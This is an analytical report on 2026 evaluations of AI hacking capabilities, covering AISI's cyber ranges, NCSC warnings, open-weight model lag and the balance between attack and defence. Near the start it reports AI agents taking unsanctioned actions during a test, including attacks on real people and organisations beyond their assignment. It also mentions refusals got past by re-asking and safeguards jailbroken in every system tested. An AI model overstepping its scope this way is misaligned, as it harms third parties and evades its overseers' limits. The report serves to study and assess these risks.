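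Whether an action counts as cheating can depend on how carefully the tester wrote the rules. In a separate incident, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during a cyber evaluation, including attacks on "real people and organisations". Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that the institute knew of no real-world harm. AISI published some of its prompts. After reading them, the Harvard security expert Bruce Schneier concluded that the models had gone well beyond their assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions", according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

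AISI's definition sensibly covers both kinds of behaviour, but identifying the first kind requires judging what the scope was. Two testers who read the same transcripts but disagree about an unwritten limit could report different rates of cheating, so the published rates are more precise than the concept of cheating allows.

The distinction is even harder to draw on Zero Energy. AISI had switched off internet access, so the models could not look up answers or get into other people's systems. But it had also asked them to find unplanned weaknesses, and the configuration mistake was one. A test designer might call the mistake a flaw in the test, but an attacker would see it as a flaw in the network, of a kind that real companies also have without knowing it. Using it was not cheating in any useful sense, though it let the models skip a barrier AISI had wanted to test.

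### The warning of 1 December

The National Cyber Security Centre responded on the day AISI published its results, in a post by Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer. The agency had helped review the range's design, so it understood the test well, but its response is not an independent check. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the main passages. The table separates what Zero Energy supports from what the agency adds.

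| The agency's statement | Support from Zero Energy | What the agency adds |
|---|---|---|
| The result is "a significant step up in cyber capability" | Two models beat a network that an older one could not | A judgement of size, which AISI has not measured |
| The most capable models found and carried out a complex attack path | Direct: AISI observed this | Nothing |
| This is not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today" | Direct: AISI tested one network, with no one defending it | Nothing |
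| The newest models may be able to break into some British company networks, which the agency calls "possible – perhaps likely" | Indirect: weaker networks should be easier | Its knowledge of how secure British organisations are |
| Such attacks would probably be detectable | None | Its own expertise |
| Open models will probably have comparable abilities during 2027 | The level they would have to reach | A forecast based on AISI's estimates of the delay |
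| A risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date | Strong: models can now do things they could not do then | A judgement about what those analyses assumed |
| Organisations should reduce their exposure to the internet and patch within hours | None on whether this would have stopped the models | Established advice, with more urgency |

The statement about UK networks goes furthest beyond the test. 陈 (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Haigh based it on the level of security that the agency usually sees in companies. He singled out networks that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed certification, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, which the agency wrote for organisations that run essential services.

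The reasoning is sound but limited. A model that can break into a network built to good practice can probably break into some less carefully built ones. The Last Ones is arguably better evidence for this than Zero Energy, because it simulates a weakly defended company and models had been finishing it since April. The Zero Energy results also show that the newest models can succeed repeatedly and don't need someone to have left a route for them.

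But the claim is also very modest. The share of networks could be 2% or 50%, and human hackers already break into some British companies every week. The phrase "perhaps likely" hedges twice. The statement would be hard to prove wrong, and a minister could not use it to estimate how many companies are newly at risk. To allow that estimate, the agency would have to publish what it knows about the security of British networks, or test models on copies of ordinary ones.

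The claim also concerns what the models could do without safeguards, and public users do not have the version AISI tested. AISI's point about open models addresses this difference, because a test without safeguards would become realistic once an open model reached the same level of capability.

According to KBY Technologies, the agency's date for this relies on a delay of four to six months between closed and open models. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, and the seven-month figure came from the ranges, which are the closer comparison. The difference has little effect on the conclusion, because OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026 and even a ten-month delay, the longest that AISI measured in 2025, would end in September 2027. It is less certain that the pattern will hold at all. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open models would match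 the unusually large jumps that closed models had made since April.

The statement about old risk analyses has the firmest support. Anyone who assessed their organisation's risks in 2025 could have read in the Trends Report that models still struggled with multi-stage attacks. The Safety Report of February 2026 also said that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attack sequences. Twelve successes in 12 runs make that assumption unsafe for planning, even though the attacks started from a foothold and faced no defenders. Organisations therefore need to check their old analyses, though some may still reach the right conclusion, for example because the organisation had already isolated its most important systems.

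The practical advice has the weakest connection to the test. The agency's first priority is the part of a network that faces the internet. It asks organisations to disconnect whatever does not need to be online, to patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)", and to retire old systems they cannot maintain. Because of the configuration mistake, the models did not have to get past the outward-facing machines in Zero Energy, so the result is least informative about this part of the attack. AISI also has not published a comparison of the range with a fully patched copy.

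None of this makes the advice wrong. Haigh acknowledged that the measures were not new but said they were newly urgent. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, a post by a firm that sells Cyber Essentials certification, makes the same point to small businesses. The case for the measures comes from long experience of real break-ins, including the AI-assisted attacks of the autumn. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that those attacks exploited no new weaknesses. Zero Energy explains why the agency wanted organisations to act sooner.

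AISI's next version of the range should test the first priority more directly. It will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. Comparing the results will show how much protection the outer defences provide against a model that can already handle the rest of the attack.

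## How agencies, researchers and the press weigh the trends against defence

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked its warning of 1 December 2026 to a published test. Other official statements from 2026 about attack and defence are harder to trace to a measurement. They rely on patch counts, intelligence or arguments about how defenders work, and some give no evidence. AISI has done the most to turn its own measurements into advice, by estimating how long defenders have before attackers can download models as capable as today's best.

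### AISI's preparation window

In July 2026, AISI described the lag between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time", much the same idea as the "adaptation buffer" in the Trends Report, but applied to hacking. AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model whose scores an open-weight model matches and counting the months between the two releases.

GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones range it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the same range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never led at hacking. AISI's headline figure of a four to seven month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 but is too short for V4-Pro on long attacks.

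The Trends Report had also shown open models lagging further behind on longer tasks, with a lag of four months on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and up to eight months on METR's time-horizon tasks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested that developers of open models might be concentrating on popular benchmarks, or that their models might struggle more with long tasks. The July results favour the explanation that the models struggle with long tasks, because AISI keeps its cyber tasks private and developers cannot train on them.

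The lag is only part of the time defenders have. If *L* is the lag, *d* is the time defenders take to start using the closed model, and *a* is the time attackers take to adopt the open one, the preparation time is

*L* − *d* + *a*.

If the lag is five months and attackers adopt the open model immediately, a hospital that needs three months to buy and approve a tool has two months to use it before attackers catch up. AISI does not estimate how long defenders (*d*) or attackers (*a*) take to adopt a model. It also did not tune the open-weight models to get the best results from them, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than its estimate.

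Some attackers face no lag. Martin reported in November that attackers were using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", and a reseller can provide a closed model as soon as its developer releases it. The window is therefore a better guide to when a capability becomes common than to when the first criminals get it.

Open-weight models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and V4-Pro, at $0.28. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, usually in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Low prices help an attacker most with simple tasks that a cheap model can finish, because a model that stalls halfway through a network is poor value even if it is cheap.

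AISI has also considered how AI could help defenders directly. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a post introducing its joint work with the NCSC, discusses uses such as hardening systems and detecting threats. In the post, AISI reports that its research had demonstrated progress by AI agents in attack scenarios. It had no comparable measured trend for defence, and asks what improvements AI could deliver there.

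### The NCSC's case for attackers and for defenders

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". His argument, as Martin (2026) describes it in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, rests on how attackers and defenders work rather than on test scores. Attackers can tell when an exploit works, a clear signal that suits automated tools and that defenders often lack. Defenders also act on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

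Chismon opens the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. This difference helps explain why capability charts concentrate on attack. A computer can check whether a model has found a flag, but judging whether a model has made a company safer takes people, time and a view of what the company can tolerate, so the lack of a trend line for defence is not evidence that defensive skills have stagnated.

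The argument is strongest for work on live networks. It applies less to software developers, who can look for flaws in source code and test a repair before releasing it. In DARPA's contest, an input that triggered a flaw gave defenders nearly as clear a signal as attackers get. However, human reviewers later rejected many AI-written patches that had passed the automatic tests. Chismon also recommends that organisations start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence, and judge each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

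The NCSC's annual review, published six weeks later, sounds more favourable to defenders. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes its judgement that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the environment, can monitor and change it, and can decide what behaviour is acceptable. According to the review, this advantage depends on investment and disciplined adoption. The two positions are compatible if Chismon describes the present and the review describes what defenders could achieve, but reading only one would give the wrong idea of the agency's view.

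The review also gives no doubling time for its forecasts. Officials cite the surge in flaws that software makers are finding as evidence of the change AI is bringing. The review calls it "highly likely" (roughly 80–90% on the government's scale) that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. It also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in cyber operations by then. In June, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had forecast that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

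The NCSC's assessment to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. That is a broader basis than any set of tests, but outsiders cannot tell how much AISI's results influenced the judgements. The broad conclusion has changed little since the NCSC's assessment to 2027, which said AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective and efficient. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC still expects gains in speed, scale and efficiency, and considers it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change what hostile groups want. The newer models seem to have changed the agency's sense of urgency more than its view of the threat itself.

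### The Five Eyes alert and the UN panel

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint alert. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they say they expect frontier models to exceed what industry anticipates and to transform both offence and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

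The agencies cite no test, incident count or estimate of a doubling time. AISI wrote in a July post that the jumps it saw in two models in April prompted "international warnings to act". If the agencies' alert was one of those warnings, AISI's measurements probably contributed to it, but readers of the alert could not have known this or the caveats, such as the lack of security staff in AISI's cyber ranges. The agencies also assume, without arguing for it, that AI will help attackers sooner than defenders. They write that AI "accelerates" threats now and will improve defence "over time". Three months later, Martin noted that the nature of the promised transformation was still unclear.

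In July, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took a broader view in its *Preliminary Report*, which covers seven areas, from science to human rights. The panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. This is close to the "evidence dilemma" in the Safety Report, but Bengio co-signed a message on the new report's release, so the agreement between the two reports should not count as two independent findings.

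The panel's warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities is harder to support with AISI's data than it might seem. The claim requires a common measure of the two, but AISI measures safeguards in hours of expert effort and capabilities mainly in success rates and task lengths. The data provide much better support for the weaker claim that, by December 2025, AISI's testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tried.

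### What researchers and think tanks conclude

Several researchers reached a view on attack and defence before the Trends Report existed. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) draws on benchmarks, a literature review and a survey of experts. It concludes that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, although most AI attacks on software had been demonstrated only in research settings. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, because it let them do more defensive work and respond to attacks in real time.

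CNAS thought this could change, partly because the best results were becoming more expensive. A rich attacker can spend all its money on one valuable target, whereas a defender has to spread its money across every system. AISI's later finding that large token budgets greatly lengthen the time horizon supports part of this argument. But in AISI's results on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost only $168, so cost may do less to restrict such attacks to rich attackers than CNAS expected.

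In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, also expect attackers to benefit first. They explain that AI can compress reconnaissance, searching for flaws and deceiving staff into fewer steps. Checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing patches are harder to speed up, because several teams have to work together without breaking anything. The National Academies suggest that defenders could later gain a lasting advantage from AI that continuously checks and repairs their systems, since defenders can see more of their own networks than attackers can.

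The same experts write that no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities, and that these capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them. Their forecast of an early advantage for attackers is therefore based on reasoning about how the work is organised, much like Chismon's. They compare the situation with the early internet, when security got less priority because it was hard to quantify, while capability was easy to demonstrate.

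*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists features of cyber conflict that make test scores hard to interpret. For example, advantage comes from using a capability, not from possessing it, and cyber conflict is hard to observe directly. AISI's tests show what a model makes possible for anyone who has it, so they are much closer to measuring possession than use.

Supporters of a defence-first strategy argue that defenders have a limited window to act. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, calls for urgent defensive measures in the United States. It cites assessments that China either already has models with similar cyber abilities or will develop them in just under a year. The lag of four to seven months that AISI reports is relevant because GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro are both Chinese. That lag is shorter than the upper end of the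 CSIS range, but it covers only published models, and a government or company may hold back a better one. The strategy is still sensible if the window is shorter than expected, because repairs take time in any case.

Security companies can compare the trends with the attacks they investigate. Chris Anley, chief scientist at NCC Group, wrote in response to the February Safety Report that the company saw generative AI used in social engineering but little evidence of AI coordinating and carrying out attacks (NCC Group, *Is there a way for defenders to get the upper hand?*, 2026). He expected that to change, and thought the first sign would be faster and more competent attackers, which might be hard to detect at first.

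Anley also gave three reasons for optimism. Defenders can use the best models openly, while attackers have to hide their activity. Defensive knowledge is shared widely, so models learn more of it than of secret attack techniques. And when both sides find the same flaw, the defenders repair it. The first advantage depends on the lag AISI measures, which shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. The third depends on repairs reaching the systems people use.

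### Opposite headlines about safeguards

Trade publications drew contrasting messages from the Trends Report in December 2025. BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, ran the headline *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (Werner, 2025). CIR Magazine, a magazine for risk managers, ran *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

CIR Magazine followed the government's press release closely. It repeated the phrase "huge strides" and the misleading claim of progress "between model generations", but kept the caveat that every system remained vulnerable.

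Werner kept more of AISI's caveats. He mentioned that protection was uneven, that biological misuse was better defended against than other areas, and that the findings were not meant to predict the future. His headline, however, compares speeds, which AISI had not done. Such a comparison is meaningless because one published ratio is of hours spent on jailbreaks and the other is of task lengths. Comparing them anyway would put safeguards far ahead, since expert effort rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, while a time horizon that doubles every eight months grows by only about 70% in that time (2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7).

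The trade association techUK published a plainer summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which was more accurate and informative than the other two articles. It said that safeguards had improved, but that vulnerabilities remained and protection varied substantially between developers and kinds of misuse. It also included AISI's finding that models still struggled with multi-stage attacks.

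Press coverage can also present an uncertain finding as settled. ComplexDiscovery discussed the February Safety Report under the heading "The Offense-Defense Imbalance", although Bengio and colleagues had called the balance uncertain. The article explains that defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws. Its case for an imbalance rests on the lack of standard quality checks for AI security products, which hinders defenders but does not show which side is ahead.

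The UK government had helped to raise expectations by presenting the Trends Report in its factsheet as an "authoritative picture" that would cut through hype. Its press release included the plainest caveat, describing the results as "controlled tests, not real-world use", but neither CIR Magazine nor Werner repeated that phrase.

### What the defensive figures count

*Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year and credited language models for the volume. Horne said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI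 and found that attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that had barely changed.

The number of exploited flaws can rise sharply even if the share exploited stays constant. If attackers exploit 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, they exploit 1,400. The total for 2025 was under 50,000, so the same share would have been fewer than 700, and the number exploited would have at least doubled. This count doesn't measure how many organisations each flaw affected, and attackers may yet exploit more of the flaws disclosed late in 2026. The constant share does suggest that attackers had not become much better at turning a typical newly disclosed flaw into an attack.

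Finding flaws can also outpace repairing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) described VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and a further 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. The true share could be higher, because maintainers may repair flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and some reports may be duplicates or too recent to have been dealt with. Still, the backlog supports Chismon's point that the human part of defence is slow.

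The British government has started to use AI on its own networks too. Project DROMOS, planned as a four-week pilot, expanded into live government systems and found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. A further £70 million will pay for a centre to find vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that detect and block attacks. Ministers clearly take the threat seriously, but the protection this spending buys can't be judged until the government publishes how many of the issues DROMOS found have been repaired by its staff, and how quickly.

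In September, Martin wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 3 November, officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

These statements do not necessarily conflict. AI-assisted attacks can rise without attacks rising overall, because some criminals may have replaced older tools with AI. Investigators also need time to recognise the new tools. The attacks described in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* do not depend only on software flaws. Installing every patch that Microsoft released in October would not fix the agency's examples of weaknesses that AI can find in minutes, which Martin reports are a forgotten key and an unprotected API (a connection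 through which programs exchange data).

The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI agent run hacking tools. Security testers originally built such frameworks to check their own or their clients' defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The NCSC found that these frameworks search exhaustively, learn from failures and cost little to run, but are noisy and so easy to detect. A defender who watches the network has a good chance against them for now, though the agency warns that later versions may be stealthier.

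### Why a patch count cannot be subtracted from a doubling time

The two trends may not be directly comparable, though a reader could conclude from their doubling times that attack is growing about twice as fast as defence. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year. Flaws are being recorded at a rate of about 114,000 a year, more than 2.3 times the 2025 total, which corresponds to a doubling time of ten months or less.

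A time horizon cannot be weighed against a patch count, because the first measures the length of tasks and the second counts repairs. A move from one-hour to two-hour tasks might expose no more companies or thousands more, depending on how many have weaknesses that take between one and two hours to exploit. Nobody has published that distribution. Similarly, a repaired flaw may have been trivial or the only route into a hospital's systems.

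The two trends also share a cause. Better models find more flaws for software makers to patch, so the record patch counts partly result from the capability trend. Horne can therefore cite the counts as evidence both that flaws are easier to find and that defenders are fixing them faster. Subtracting one trend from the other would treat them as opposing forces despite their shared cause.

A published patch protects a system only once it is installed, and before then it can show attackers where the flaw is. If attackers need *e* days after disclosure to write a working exploit and an organisation takes *i* days to install the patch, the organisation is exposed for *i* − *e* days if *i* is greater than *e*, and otherwise not at all.

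| Situation | Flaws | Days to exploit | Days to install | Total days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| AI helps attackers and doubles the flaws found | 2 | 1 | 30 | 58 |
| The same, with much faster installation | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the same doubling in patches can accompany more than twice the exposure or less than a fifth of it. The result depends on how long organisations take to install the patches, which neither the patch count nor AISI's trend measures. The example leaves out flaws that attackers find on their own before disclosure. More patches clearly help against those flaws, provided organisations install them.

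### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would measure the same outcome as both sides improve. For instance, testers could build a set of ordinary company networks and record how often an attacker steals a particular file. They would run every combination of older and newer AI in attack and defence, with fixed budgets. Suppose the attacker succeeded at these rates:

| | Older defences | Defences with the newest AI |
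|---|---|---|
| Older attacking model | 30% | 5% |
| Newest attacking model | 80% | 20% |

In this invented case, attackers have become much more capable, but if both sides use the newest AI, the attackers' success rate falls from 30% to 20%, which would mean AI had helped defenders overall. AISI's results on Zero Energy resemble the column for older defences, because the attacking models changed and the protection did not. A chart of that column alone would rise as models improved, whichever side was gaining.

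The outcome also depends on who adopts the tools. If every attacker uses the newest model but only a share *q* of organisations has the newest defences, the average success rate is

80% × (1 − *q*) + 20% × *q*.

With *q* at 20%, attackers succeed 68% of the time, up from the original 30%. Their success rate falls back to 30% only if *q* reaches 83%. The same two technologies can therefore favour either side, and a laboratory test cannot show which without data on adoption.

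The scoring would have to count the harm defenders cause. An AI that disconnected the whole company at the first alert would stop nearly every attack but be useless, which is Chismon's point about botched defensive actions. Testers would need to record how often the company's services went down and how many harmless actions the defending AI blocked. They would also need networks that resemble real ones, including neglected ones, since a result from a well-built network is weak evidence of how the AI would perform in a council office with software from 2012.

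Researchers could then check the test against data from real organisations. The most useful data would be the time to install critical patches, the time to notice an intruder, and the number of successful break-ins at a fixed group of organisations, whether or not AI was involved. The National Academies' experts considered what metrics could track the attacker's advantage because reliable ones are lacking. Insurers, security firms and government departments already hold some of these figures, so collecting them may depend more on getting these bodies to disclose them than on new research.

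### How much weight the trends deserve

The Five Eyes agencies describe their practical advice, such as patching faster and replacing unsupported systems, as "not new", and an organisation should follow most of it whether the doubling time is four months or 12. A forecast of capabilities matters more when the cost depends on timing, for example when a hospital is deciding whether to replace a system this winter or in 2028.

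For such decisions, the trends provide early warning. AISI saw a model complete a simulated network attack in April 2026, about five months before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC later reported. An official who waited for incident data would have lost that time. But the attacks that came differed from those the ranges simulate. According to the NCSC, the attackers' tools gave them "no new capability", and much of the change was in speed, persistence and cost. AISI's warning was right that the threat was growing, but it was less informative about the form it would take first.

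Another reason to take AISI's trends seriously is that it reuses the same tasks. A fixed task stays equally difficult, whereas incident counts change when victims report more or investigators look harder. Sceptics can reply that consistent tests did not produce stable predictions, since AISI cut its estimated doubling time from eight months to 4.7 and repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. The revisions make a precise date hard to trust, but they are a poor reason to expect slower progress, because the errors AISI has reported were all underestimates.

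AISI's trends are also more credible because it has access to unreleased models and no product to sell. But developers choose what to show it, and readers have to trust results they cannot reproduce. AISI tests models without safeguards, which most criminals cannot yet use, but the open-weight lag suggests that they may be able to in less than a year.

The simulated networks had no security staff, which is a serious limitation. The frameworks in use this autumn are noisy, which suggests that an alert team would catch many attacks. However, many organisations have no such team. The NCSC says that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, which implies that the victims had left basic weaknesses open. A test without defenders is more realistic for such organisations than for a bank that monitors its network day and night.

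The skills in AISI's tests are also useful to defenders, so a rising trend could benefit both sides. Anley's view that defenders remove flaws permanently supports this, as does Microsoft's record month. Chismon replies that equal skill does not bring equal benefit, because defenders need permission, testing and time before they can act. The ledger of 217 fixes supports him more than it supports Anley, at least for software whose maintainers have little money or staff. The optimistic view is better supported for large software companies with automated testing.

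The trends contain no data on who uses the models, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Anthropic has some data of this kind. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts linked to malicious cyber activity and used a standard catalogue of attack techniques to classify what the users did. Security staff often judge how dangerous an attacker is by technical sophistication and range of techniques, but the study found that these measures can be misleading. This makes it hard to infer danger directly from a difficulty level, since a simple method used widely may do more harm than an expert method used once.

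Such data also have gaps, because Anthropic sees only the misuse it detects on its own service. The data omit criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers, and more attackers may do this as the lag shrinks. Company records would then cover less and less of the actual misuse, although AISI's tests would still show what those attackers could do.
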